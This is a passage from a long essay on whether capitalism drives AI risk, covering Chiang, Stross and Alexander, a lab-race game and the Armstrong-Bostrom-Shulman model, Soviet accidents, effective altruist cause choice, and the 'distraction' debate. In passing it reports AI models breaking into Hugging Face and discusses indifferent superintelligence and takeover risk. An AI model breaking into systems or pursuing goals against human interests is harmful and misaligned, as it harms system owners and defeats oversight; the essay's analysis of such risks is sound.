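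Stross's main example is the car industry, which he groups with oil, road-building and insurance. Road accidents kill about one and a quarter million people a year as a side effect of selling cars. Regulators have made cars much safer, but Stross thinks regulation often fails, either because the industry captures the regulator or because the rules come too late. For example, European rules on website cookies would have been useful in the mid-1990s but arrived in 2011. Stross did not expect human-like AI any time soon, and he used the history of companies to predict what they would do with the software they already had. This is a more modest use of the comparison between companies and AI than Chiang's.

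### Scott Alexander's reply

In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander agreed that a superintelligence would be something like a corporation. Both are optimizers, systems that push hard towards one result. Evolution optimizes for reproduction, capitalism for money and electoral politics for votes, and each neglects most of what people care about. Facebook's employees all know that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, so in a sense the company knows it too, but it has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence might understand human values just as well and be just as indifferent to them.

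Alexander didn't see how any of this made the fear absurd. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but that gives no reason to doubt that real black holes exist. Chiang's comparison is an even worse reason to dismiss AI risk, because it relies on a real similarity in how the two things work. Stars run on nuclear fusion, as a fusion power station would, and this similarity doesn't suggest that fusion power stations are impossible.

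Alexander was just as unhappy with the charge of projection. Such explanations are easy to invent for any belief, and he invented several. In one, Einstein imagined stars that suck up everything around them because he was a superstar who helped physics departments suck up the universities' money. Explaining beliefs this way can also do harm. Alexander described amateur therapists who hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, tell her that she must unconsciously hate them herself, and are then shocked to learn that the husband has been abusing them.

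The worry also did not begin with Silicon Valley's capitalists. Alexander credits it to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time. Stephen Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers endorsed it before the billionaires did. Lovely (2024) points out in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* that Alan Turing was already predicting in 1951 that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Alexander compares Chiang's argument to dismissing global warming because Hollywood celebrities campaign against it and Hollywood has a bad record of sexual harassment.

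But the theory and the industry soon became connected. Lovely reports that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get early money from Peter Thiel, and that Sam Altman called Yudkowsky's role "critical" in the decision to start OpenAI. Chiang's psychological account may well explain why rich founders found the idea so gripping, but it doesn't establish whether the idea is true.

Some of the first commenters on Alexander's post wrote that he had missed the point, because Chiang was criticizing capitalism, not assessing AI. They took Chiang to be arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the same reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous, and a reader can accept this argument and still worry about both.

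That is the best way to read most of the essay, but Chiang did make claims about AI. He wrote that the sincerity of the fears "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat", and that nobody needed to worry about DeepMind's research. He argued that the techniques behind the program that had just become the world's best Go player were no use for physical tasks such as scrambling eggs. He also argued that the idea of superintelligence was so vague that a superintelligent AI could just as easily be a benevolent genie or a mathematician absorbed in its theorems.

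Alexander's post doesn't answer these points, though some of his commenters did. A sufficiently powerful machine whose only goal was proving theorems would have a use for every computer in the world and for the materials to build more. A harmless machine in one laboratory would not stop somebody else from building a harmful one. The remark about eggs is less convincing now, since the models that broke into Hugging Face didn't need hands to do it. Chiang held to his view in *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* (2023), an essay for the *New Yorker*. He dismissed the usual doomsday story, in which the machine makes paper clips instead of picking strawberries. He feared instead that corporations would use AI to destroy the environment and the working class for the sake of their shareholders.

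### How far the likeness goes

Chiang's point about insight undermines his own conclusion. He thought a superintelligent machine should realize that covering the planet with strawberries is in nobody's interest. But the companies he criticizes employ thousands of people who are capable of that insight, and the companies carry on anyway. Intelligence inside a system evidently doesn't guarantee that the system will question its goal. Anyone who accepts Chiang's account of Facebook therefore has a reason to take the strawberry picker more seriously.

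If Stross is right, governments have had well over a century to learn how to control companies and still do it badly. They are unlikely to do better on their first attempt to control an artificial agent that thinks faster than they do.

The first difference between corporations and AI is speed. Stross himself warned that the law would cope even worse with "true AIs" than with corporations, because they would change too quickly. Uber was eight years old and had spread around the world by the time the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service, while software can spread that far in an afternoon.

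Companies also can't operate without people. Employees can strike, leak documents or resign, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic, and a company needs living customers to earn revenue, so it has a financial reason to keep people alive. An AI system that could run its own power stations and factories would not have that reason.

The law also has power over companies that it might not have over a machine. A company exists because the law recognizes it, and a court can fine it, break it up or dissolve it, and send its directors to prison. No court could dissolve a program that had copied itself onto computers in a dozen countries. In *Dude you broke the future* (2018), a discussion of Stross's talk on the website MetaFilter, a reader made the related objection that a company has to adapt when customers, rivals and the rest of society push back, whereas the imagined paper-clip machine responds to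 nothing outside its goal.

All these differences make the machine more dangerous than the company, if somebody builds it. Lovely drew that conclusion in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a post in the newsletter Obsolete about his article. He wrote that it is "not exactly reassuring" when left-wing friends tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence.

Chiang and Alexander may both have pictured the wrong kind of AI. Today's language models learn from human writing and mostly do what people ask, unlike a machine that single-mindedly pursues strawberries. A company also has little to gain from building a ruthless machine that would predictably harm it. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence to the contrary. How often such incidents happen depends partly on how carefully developers train and test their models, and therefore on their incentives to be careful.

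### A race between two laboratories

The argument from cause and effect starts from that incentive. A small game with invented numbers shows how competition could make sensible people careless.

Two laboratories are racing to build a powerful AI. The winner gains 10, but if its AI causes a disaster, it gains nothing and both laboratories lose 30. A careful laboratory never causes a disaster, but it is slower than a careless one. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 5. If only one is careless, it always wins, but its AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, so it can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. The careful laboratory gains nothing and bears the same risk, so it can expect −3. If both are careless, each again has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is still 10 percent, so each can expect 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 30 = 1.5.

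| One laboratory's expected result | If its rival is careful | If its rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 5 | −3 |
| It is careless | 6 | 1.5 |

Each laboratory does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. It gets 6 instead of 5 if the rival is careful, and 1.5 instead of −3 if the rival is careless. So both cut corners and end up with 1.5 each, though they would have had 5 each if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither laboratory is greedy or reckless, and replacing the managers with nicer ones would not change the outcome. Marxists have long made the same argument about replacing factory owners with kinder ones.

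Now suppose the laboratories split the 10 equally, whoever wins. A laboratory that cuts corners against a careful rival still wins the race, but it can expect only 0.9 × 5 − 3, or 1.5, instead of the 5 it would get by being careful. If its rival cuts corners, it can expect 1.5 whether or not it does the same. So neither laboratory now has an incentive to cut corners, although the machine is just as dangerous as before.

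Even an unequal split can help. There is no incentive to be careless against a careful rival once the winner has to hand over more than a ninth of the prize, which an ordinary tax could achieve. If the rival is careless, that incentive disappears only when the shares are equal.

The incentive to cut corners also depends on how dangerous the laboratories think the machine is. If they believed that a careless winner had more than a one-in-eight chance of causing a disaster, they would no longer gain by cutting corners against a careful rival, even if the winner kept everything. They would still gain by doing so against a careless rival, so each laboratory would want proof that the other was being careful, which outside inspectors could provide. Good evidence about the risk could therefore change how companies behave without changing who owns them, a possibility that people who treat research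 on the risk as a distraction from economics tend to overlook.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a more general model with any number of teams. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. A team's "enmity" is how much it minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who builds the AI, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

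The model can be solved exactly if no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If capability varies between 0 and some maximum, µ, each of *n* teams with an enmity of *e* chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. When µ is 1, two teams with full enmity choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to zero for two teams, but only to 60 percent for five.

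Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger. If the two fiercely opposed teams learn how capable they are, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds, because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks, and a team that knows its rival is close behind can't slow down without risking its lead.

On this scale, the two laboratories in the simple game have an enmity of only a quarter, because losing the race is much better for them than a disaster. Splitting the prize equally reduces the enmity to zero. So even a fairly mild dislike of losing can start a dangerous race.

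Enmity has sources other than the profit motive, however. Companies have it because they compete for customers, and governments have it because they fear each other's armies. As remedies, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects. A socialist can reply that common ownership is the surest way to merge projects, which is true within one country. The researchers' model also assumes that the first AI will be decisive. If a company loses little by coming second by a few months, it is less tempted to cut corners.

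### What happened inside the companies

Lovely's article, the cover story of Jacobin's winter 2024 issue, gives evidence that real companies behave like those in the game. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red", raised the level of risk it would accept and rushed out its own chatbot, Bard. Employees who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar". The release led to no catastrophe, but Google took more risk because a rival had moved first, as the companies in the game do.

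Lovely also shows how hard it has been to protect a laboratory from the market. DeepMind's founders grew worried about what Google would do with their inventions and tried to break away in 2017. Google raised their pay, and they stayed. OpenAI had a non-profit board with a legal duty to humanity instead of to investors, and in November 2023 that board dismissed Altman. The dismissal interrupted a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, offered jobs to the whole staff. Most of them threatened to take the offer unless Altman returned, and he was back within a week.

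Many people remember Altman's dismissal as a fight between safety and profit, but Lovely notes that later reporting attributed it to a general mistrust of Altman. The episode is better evidence that money can override an unusual company charter than that it overrode a particular safety measure.

A developer at a leading AI laboratory told Lovely that the heads of these labs mostly see profit as a way to raise funds, because they expect AI to make money unnecessary. But their investors press for a return. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, doubted that intentions matter much under such pressure. Markus Anderljung of the think tank GovAI said that anyone who dislikes capitalism now should be more worried about an economy run largely by AI systems trained to maximize profit.

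Lovely concluded that the real contest was "capitalism versus humanity", with trillion-dollar companies on one side and civil society on the other. He meant this as a reason for socialists to take extinction seriously, and his 2026 book, *Obsolete*, proposes what they should do about it. He therefore accepts much of the misdiagnosis version but rejects its conclusion, since if capitalism makes developers careless, there is more reason to fear the machines they build.

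The article also contains evidence that profit is not the only motive. Yudkowsky was seventeen when he published a manifesto calling for a superintelligence to end dictatorship, hunger and death. The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks that creating one would be the greatest intellectual achievement of all time, and has said that people should not resist being succeeded by machines. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company, told Lovely that part of the attraction is the fantasy of being the "doom king". People with ambitions like these could work in a state laboratory as easily as in a private one.

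### Races without shareholders

Readers of Lovely's article soon objected that the Soviet Union had no capitalists and was hardly a careful developer of dangerous technology.

The Soviet government signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were lying, and they kept trying to compete.

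Chernobyl is even harder to blame on capitalism. Soviet engineers discovered in 1983 that lowering the control rods into a reactor of that type could briefly increase its power, but nobody corrected the fault or put a proper warning in the operating instructions. On 25 April 1986, the regional grid controller asked the plant to postpone a safety test because Kiev needed the electricity. A less prepared night shift took over the test, and the reactor exploded. The plant had no shareholders, but it was still expected to deliver output, and there was no independent regulator or free press to expose the fault.

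In 1979, a private company's reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, but a strong containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. The state-owned reactor at Chernobyl had no such building. The comparison suggests that strict public rules for a private company can protect people better than public ownership without outside scrutiny, though two accidents can't settle which system is safer.

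A Marxist can answer that the Soviet weapons programmes were a response to hostile capitalist states, and that nobody would need them in a socialist world. No one can test this, but history gives some reason to doubt it. The Soviet Union and China were both communist when their troops fought on the border in 1969. Foreign threats also didn't make Soviet officials leave the flawed control rods at Chernobyl unchanged.

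The philosopher David Chalmers objected in an interview with Lovely that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build AGI. Lovely answered that he had described the world as it is, in which the leading laboratories are all corporations, and had made few claims about how another system would behave. He also thought that a government has more reason than a company to hesitate, because it has to worry about unemployment and unrest and deal with any disaster, while a company saves on wages by automating its work and can leave other people to bear most of the harm from a disaster.

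This seems right for a government that mainly wants to stay popular, but it is less convincing for one that expects a war. The Soviet leadership had also done little to prevent the Chernobyl disaster, even though it had to bear the enormous damage.

Ownership may matter more for the speed of the race. People who own computers collect the income from them, so investors will spend heavily on data centres if they expect AI to be profitable. An official who spent a fifth of the national income on computers would be blamed if they proved useless and would receive little of the gain if they didn't. AI therefore probably develops faster under capitalism than it would in a planned economy, which leaves safety researchers less time. Some of Lovely's critics accepted this but doubted that the difference was large enough to make the economic system the main issue.

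Governments are already part of the AI race. In 2017 China's leadership announced a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a publicly funded programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach AGI first. Such a programme would reduce the role of private profit but might well increase hostility between the two countries.

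Altman told the Senate in 2023 that slowing down could let China get ahead. Lovely had a good reply. He cited Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, and two political scientists, who had found that Chinese researchers put their own language models two or three years behind the American ones. China also relied so heavily on adapting foreign research that an American slowdown would probably slow it down too. The reply is weaker now that the best Chinese models are only months behind. Yudkowsky's answer, which Lovely also reports, doesn't depend on who is ahead. He argues that China has no interest in committing suicide along with everyone else. He wants a treaty that would put the world's AI hardware in a limited number of data centres under international supervision, with the same rules for every government. In terms of the game, he is trying to persuade both players that a disaster is likely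 and then give each a way to check on the other.

There is good reason, then, to believe that capitalism makes the danger worse, but ending capitalism would not necessarily remove it. This is hard to see in the simple game, which assumes that a careful laboratory never causes a disaster. Suppose instead that careful work carries a 2 percent chance of disaster and careless work carries a 10 percent chance. Ending the race would then remove most of the danger, and the remaining 2 percent would be a technical problem for whoever owned the laboratory. But if nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, careful work might carry a 9 percent chance, and a socialist laboratory that pressed ahead would be almost as dangerous as a capitalist one. Without a competitor, the socialist laboratory could wait until it knew more, but it would lose that advantage as soon as another government started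 to race it.

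## Should a person who wants to do good work on AI risk or on changing the economic system?

Someone who accepts that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that competition for profit makes one more likely, still has only one career and a limited amount of money to give away. She can't spend the same years on AI safety and on organizing a union. The claim that AI safety draws attention away from the critique of capitalism is usually about how whole societies divide their attention, which researchers can try to measure. But it also implies that she would be making a mistake if she chose AI safety.

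Most of the argument about this choice has been between socialists and effective altruists. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money, and they provide much of the funding for AI safety.

### How effective altruists choose a cause

As Levov recounts in *Getting Good* (2026), most effective altruists trace their ideas to an essay that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972, during a famine in Bangladesh. Singer wrote that anyone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. He thought distance made no moral difference, so people who can cheaply save a life abroad ought to do that too. Around 2010 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill built a movement on this idea. They asked people to give away at least a tenth of their income and advised them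 on charities and careers. A typical recommendation was the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bed nets. MacAskill estimated that it could save a life for $3,400.

Effective altruists often compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, defines scale as how much welfare a problem affects. A problem is neglected if others have put little enough into it that more would still make a substantial difference, and tractable if we could reasonably expect more effort to reduce it. Effective altruists care about the difference one more person or dollar would make. MacAskill thought an extra doctor in a very poor country did about a hundred times as much good as one in Britain, where plenty of others would do the work.

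AI safety did well on two parts of this test in 2015, because the possible harm was enormous and few people were working on it. Freiman thinks the overthrow of capitalism fails on tractability. He expects that GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, would do little or nothing to bring about a revolution even if it spent all its money on anti-capitalist action.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) applies the same test to AI safety and concludes that it fails too. It argues that the problem is hardly neglected, because Anthropic's public offering valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, and that it isn't tractable, because nobody has a technical plan for safe AI. The point about neglect is weak because people who buy Anthropic's shares are mostly paying for more powerful models, and the value of an oil company doesn't show that pollution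 control has enough money. The point about tractability is more serious, although laws or a treaty might reduce the danger before anyone finds a technical solution. Effective altruists evidently disagree with both points, since their largest funder put nearly $490 million of its $840 million in 2025 grants toward reducing long-term and existential risks, mostly from AI.

### A price for a revolutionary

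Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* reviewed MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* for the *London Review of Books* in 2015. MacAskill measured good roughly in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one and a year of blindness as 0.4, so curing a blind 20-year-old who lives to 70 is worth 50 × 0.6, or 30 QALYs. By the same method, drugs for a 40-year-old with AIDS are worth 6.5 QALYs, so a donor who can pay for only one should cure the blindness.

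Srinivasan thought this way of counting had less to offer as problems became more political. MacAskill had helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics by estimating that she had a one in thirty chance of entering Parliament and that the expected value of her trying was £8 million. Srinivasan doubted that a student with less conventional ambitions would get the same encouragement. "What's the expected marginal value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary?" she asked. To answer, someone would have to estimate both the chance of creating an unrecognizably different world and the value of living in it. She also complained that MacAskill ignored the deeper sources of misery, such as debt, imperialism and the exploitation of labour, and that his movement tried to understand power only in order to align itself with it.

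Yet effective altruists were willing to use wild guesses about AI. They relied on expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Nick Bostrom had estimated that 10^52 people might live if humanity settles other star systems and learns to copy minds onto computers. Srinivasan reported that even if that estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion people alive today. (On those figures the multiple is about 10^21, which strengthens her point.) This reasoning implies that donors should fund work on reducing extinction risk instead of buying bed nets.

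This part of her essay is out of date, because many people who warn about AI today don't need such numbers. If the chance of extinction within a decade is anywhere near Evan Hubinger's 10 percent, AI is an emergency for people who are already alive. A socialist may find that figure ridiculous, but the argument no longer depends on tiny probabilities.

Her charge of inconsistency has held up better. If effective altruists can guess at the odds of preventing an AI catastrophe, they can also guess at the odds of a revolution, so uncertainty about the numbers is no reason to leave revolution out.

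### Is the principle wrong, or the way people apply it?

Robert Wiblin, who worked for MacAskill's careers charity, 80,000 Hours, called the general complaint "bizarre on its face" two months before Srinivasan's essay appeared. He argued that effective altruists should pursue political change if it does the most good, and listed people already working on immigration, criminal justice and economic policy. He admitted that few of them were revolutionaries, and said he read history as showing that gradual improvements usually turn out better than sudden upheavals. According to the movement's own wiki entry, *Systemic change*, attempts to overthrow capitalism or abolish private property are much less common than other political work.

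Olvera (2026) gives a more recent example in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*: effective altruists were the first big funders of the YIMBY movement, which campaigns to let people build more housing. That would change the system, but it would not change the ownership of land and houses, so it is unlikely to satisfy a socialist.

Srinivasan had granted Wiblin's main point. She saw "no principled reason" why effective altruists couldn't support an anti-capitalist revolution. Berkey (2017) built on this in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, arguing that the principle survives whether or not one person's efforts would help to bring about a valuable reform. If they would, effective altruists can recommend them. If they would be futile because too few others will join in, it is hard to see why anyone should make them while people are dying of malaria.

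Berkey also noticed that the charge of inconsistency applies to both sides. Effective altruists who support work to prevent extinction already accept a small chance of a large benefit as reason enough to act, so they should be open to radical politics for the same reason. But a critic who wants people to gamble on a revolution can't dismiss AI safety merely because it is also a gamble.

Berkey's dilemma leaves open how to tell which efforts are futile, and the philosopher Timothy Syme thinks effective altruists go wrong on this question. In a post on their online forum, *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection*, he calls his objection "primarily epistemic", meaning that it concerns what they accept as evidence. They trust experiments and distrust the speculative study of how societies change, so in his view they risk choosing badly even by their own standard. He complained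 that they ignored the academic field of social movement studies. One reader replied that he had never heard of it and asked for two good papers.

Syme went further and suggested that charity could do more harm than good, because it strengthens the belief that what people do with their money is nobody else's business. A critic on the forum found this very hard to believe, because a million dollars for bed nets would save about 200 lives, and encouraging that belief would have to do more harm than 200 deaths. Syme called his argument conjectural and agreed that it sounded implausible, but said the answer depended on how much one person could contribute to a revolution, how likely socialism was to happen and work, and how much better it would be. The critic guessed that there was less than a 1 percent chance that socialism would have beaten the progress made since 1950.

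So the objection is mainly to what effective altruists do, and as a criticism of them it has some force. People who are used to comparing measures such as bed nets will tend to undervalue work that nobody can test in a trial, but AI safety is also work of that kind. Freiman asks radicals to show that the $2 billion given through GiveWell, a charity evaluator, would have done more good if donors had spent it on anti-capitalist politics. GiveWell expects that money to save more than 200,000 lives. Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022) asserts that "Socialism is the most effective altruism", but nobody has produced the comparison Freiman wants. Nobody can produce it for AI safety either, because nobody can count the people a safety researcher has saved from extinction.

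### When good intentions backfire

Scott Alexander raised a different worry in an imaginary dialogue in *Beware Systemic Change* (2015). Healing the sick costs money but hardly anyone is against it, whereas changing the economic system means beating people who oppose the change. If one group of altruists gives $10 million to the Democrats and another gives $10 million to the Republicans, they have spent $20 million cancelling each other out. Even when altruists agree, they may support something terrible, as many educated people supported Stalin and eugenics.

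Srinivasan had cited Friedrich Engels, who worked at a Manchester mill to support Marx, as proof that a person could earn money for radical causes. Alexander used the same example as a warning. Engels picked out the most influential thinker of the age and paid for his work, and Alexander thought this eventually led to mass murder in a dozen countries with no lasting benefit. He later added a note saying he was no longer sure about this half of the post.

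His doubt was reasonable, because the same argument would have counted against the campaigns to abolish slavery and win women the vote, which succeeded despite fierce opposition. And Eliezer Yudkowsky may be AI safety's Engels, since his warnings, by Sam Altman's account, helped lead to the founding of OpenAI. Jacobin adds that research meant to make models safer has often made them more capable, citing the practice of training them on people's ratings of their answers. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the whole movement has grown too close to AI companies.

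Alexander listed AI risk among the causes that outsiders might find silly but would happily let others work on. That stopped being true once safety advocates asked for laws. A campaign to ban superintelligence has determined opponents, just as a campaign for higher taxes does.

### Two long shots

To see what the choice depends on, suppose a person who wants to do good has two options. They can work on AI safety, with a tiny chance of preventing the extinction of 8 billion people who each have 40 years left to live, or they can join a campaign for an economic reform that would give a billion people five extra good years.

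| | AI safety | Economic reform |
|---|---|---|
| People who benefit | 8 billion | 1 billion |
| Years gained by each | 40 | 5 |
| Chance that her work makes the difference | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected gain in life-years | 320 | 500 |

On these figures she should join the campaign. If her chance of preventing extinction is ten times higher, at one in 100 million, the expected gain from AI safety rises to 3,200 life-years and she should work on that instead. AI safety becomes the better choice once her chance exceeds about 1.6 in a billion, and nobody can estimate such a chance precisely enough to tell it from 1 in a billion.

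The table so far includes only people alive today. Longtermists think we should give far more weight to the interests of people who will live in the distant future. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023) describes this view as an outgrowth of effective altruism, which first focused on poverty and factory farming. If humanity avoids extinction and its population stays at 8 billion for another thousand years, people will live 8 trillion more years in total. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving that future is worth 8,000 life-years, or sixteen times as much as the reform. If humanity lasts a million years at that population, the same chance is worth 8 million life-years.

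The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because it assumes that the reform benefits nobody born later. Suppose the reform lasts as long as humanity does, and always gives five extra years of life to each of the billion people who would otherwise be worst off. With lifetimes of about 80 years, 12.5 billion people would benefit over a thousand years, and the expected gain would be 6,250 life-years. AI safety is still ahead, but a small change in either guess would reverse the order again.

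A longtermist can answer that extinction is permanent, whereas governments can repeal reforms. This is a good reply, but humanity might also die out from another cause. If the chance of this were 1 percent every year, humanity would last about a century on average, and the value of preventing extinction by AI would fall from 8,000 life-years to about 800. Longtermism therefore favours AI safety only if people expect the world to be fairly safe once they have dealt with AI.

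Critics on the left have another reason to distrust longtermism. Freiman cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who points out that small differences in economic growth become enormous over centuries. Someone who cared enough about the distant future might therefore take money from poor people today and give it to rich entrepreneurs, in the hope of faster growth. Cowen doesn't endorse this, and Freiman thinks no electorate would accept it. Justifying the transfer would also require great confidence that the growth would eventually reach the poor, which took decades in industrial Britain.

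But revolutionaries also ask people to wait. Berkey observes that large reforms take so long that many of today's poorest people won't live to benefit from them. A socialist who tells a donor to stop buying bed nets and fund a revolution is putting future people ahead of present ones, as longtermists are usually accused of doing.

### Why nobody can measure the odds

Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no record of how often human extinction happens or what prevents it. Historians can study past revolutions and reforms, but each happened in different circumstances, and even a complete history couldn't show how much one ordinary participant contributed.

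She could estimate a group's effect and divide it by the number of people in the group. If 10,000 safety researchers lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, their average share is one in a million, worth 320,000 life-years for people now alive. If they lower it by a thousandth of a percentage point, the average share is the one in a billion in the table. If a million campaigners raise the chance of the reform by ten percentage points, the average share is one in 10 million, as in the table. But if 10,000 dedicated organizers could raise it as much, the average share would be a hundred times larger. All four scenarios are believable, and the resulting estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

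Averages can also mislead, because political efforts often achieve nothing until enough people join. Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, imagines two donors who can each give either to GiveDirectly, where each donation would lift one person out of poverty, or to a campaign against immigration restrictions, which would lift millions out of poverty but succeeds only if both donors support it. If both give to GiveDirectly, each does the most good possible given the other's choice, but together they help two people when they could have helped millions.

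Dietz wasn't sure that effective altruists were in this position. By the time he wrote, members of Giving What We Can, Ord and MacAskill's pledge organization, had donated about $25 million. He doubted that this money would have stopped Brexit or Donald Trump's election in 2016, since Hillary Clinton lost after outspending Trump by about $370 million. But he expected the problem to persist as the movement grew, because big political campaigns attract attention and people who look for neglected causes will avoid them.

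Freiman answers with a larger version of the pond example, in which hundreds of children are drowning in a lake and the town is building a fence around it. Freiman concludes that a volunteer whose help would make no difference to the fence should work as a lifeguard and save a few children. This is right, but only because the example stipulates that the help makes no difference. If the volunteer had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being the person who gets the fence finished, and the fence would save a thousand children, the expected gain would be ten lives, which may well be more than a lifeguard would save. People who take AI safety seriously because of a small chance of an enormous benefit can't consistently treat a small chance as zero in politics.

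He has a better reply to Dietz's two donors. An organization could collect pledges of $5,000 for the campaign and take the money only if the total reached, say, $10 million. If it fell short, the donors would get their money back with a $200 bonus, so nobody would lose by going first. Trade unions have long done something similar with strike ballots, which let workers find out whether enough of them are willing to strike before anyone risks a day's pay.

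Such arrangements work when people know roughly how many supporters they need, but nobody knew how many it would take to end segregation. Many people joined the civil rights movement because they had seen others take part. A calculation that treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed leaves out an early member's influence on others, which may be their most valuable contribution. This influence matters for AI as well, because one citizen who demands a treaty on superintelligence will achieve nothing, but ten million might get one.

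So a person can't settle this choice by arithmetic, and her skills are probably a better guide. The 80,000 Hours careers quiz recommended management consulting to Srinivasan, then politics when she changed her answers to say that she was bad at maths. A good union organizer who retrains as a mediocre AI researcher has probably made the world worse, as has a good researcher who becomes a mediocre organizer. The person's view of the danger matters too. If she thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years, she has a strong reason to work on AI risk first, because people who are alive can still change the economic system later, unless AI has made that much harder by then. If she thinks the chance is one in a billion, she should probably work on the economic system instead.

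## Has talk of extinction drawn attention away from present harms?

The attention version of the distraction claim is about what newspapers print, what researchers study, what foundations fund and what governments do, rather than one person's choice of AI safety over union organizing. It is true only if present harms now get less attention than they would have if nobody had warned of extinction. Showing that extinction gets a lot of attention isn't enough, because that attention might have come from subjects unrelated to AI, and people who start to worry about extinction might also worry more about AI's other harms.

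### The charge

In June 2023, a few weeks after AI scientists and executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes their comparison of such talk to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the editors' reasons, which are that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other and lets a small group of technologists and executives dominate the discussion while people with other concerns go unheard.

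In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out AlgorithmWatch's position. They object that longtermist arithmetic makes any present harm look trivial, so work on present harms can't be weighed fairly against work on extinction while longtermists reason this way. They also suspect that the method favours dangers that are easy to model. Human rights abuses, for example, could weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against any threat. They find this about as plausible a path to collapse as a disobedient machine, yet longtermists give it far less thought.

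Some prominent people talk as if present harms hardly matter. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, saying that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that being replaced by smarter machines was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Anyone who thinks extinction is likely within decades will rank it above bias in a hiring program, and the question is whether efforts to fix that bias suffer as a result.

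Loi and colleagues offer some evidence of influence. A fellowship paid for by Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruist causes, placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators who ran the Senate's forums on AI policy. But only one of the nine forums was mainly about doomsday scenarios, and another was about the workforce.

Branko Marcetic made the charge again in Jacobin on 24 September 2026, with three examples from war. The first is a chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. He takes this account from CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). He also argues that the American military's trust in Maven, a targeting tool made by Peter Thiel's company Palantir, contributed to the errors that led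 it to kill scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Military staff had reportedly cut target selection from hours to a few minutes because they assumed Maven would catch any mistakes. His third example is Israel's use of AI to pick targets in Gaza.

Marcetic thinks people are so fixated on the danger of superintelligence, which he doesn't dismiss, that they are forgetting what AI already does. Richard Seymour's article in Jacobin eight days earlier made the same charge in its standfirst. Yet Marcetic himself cites news coverage of present harms. CNN reported on the ship and Bloomberg on the school, and two of the stories he cites about AI's effect on students appeared in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* that same month, when the argument over extinction was loudest. News outlets can report a harm without anyone acting on it, but his examples are poor evidence that people had forgotten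 present harms.

### Price's reply to *Nature*

Huw Price, a philosopher who helped found a centre for studying existential risk at Cambridge, thought the editors of *Nature* had overlooked a basic safety rule. He calls it "big bang, low bar", meaning that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it.

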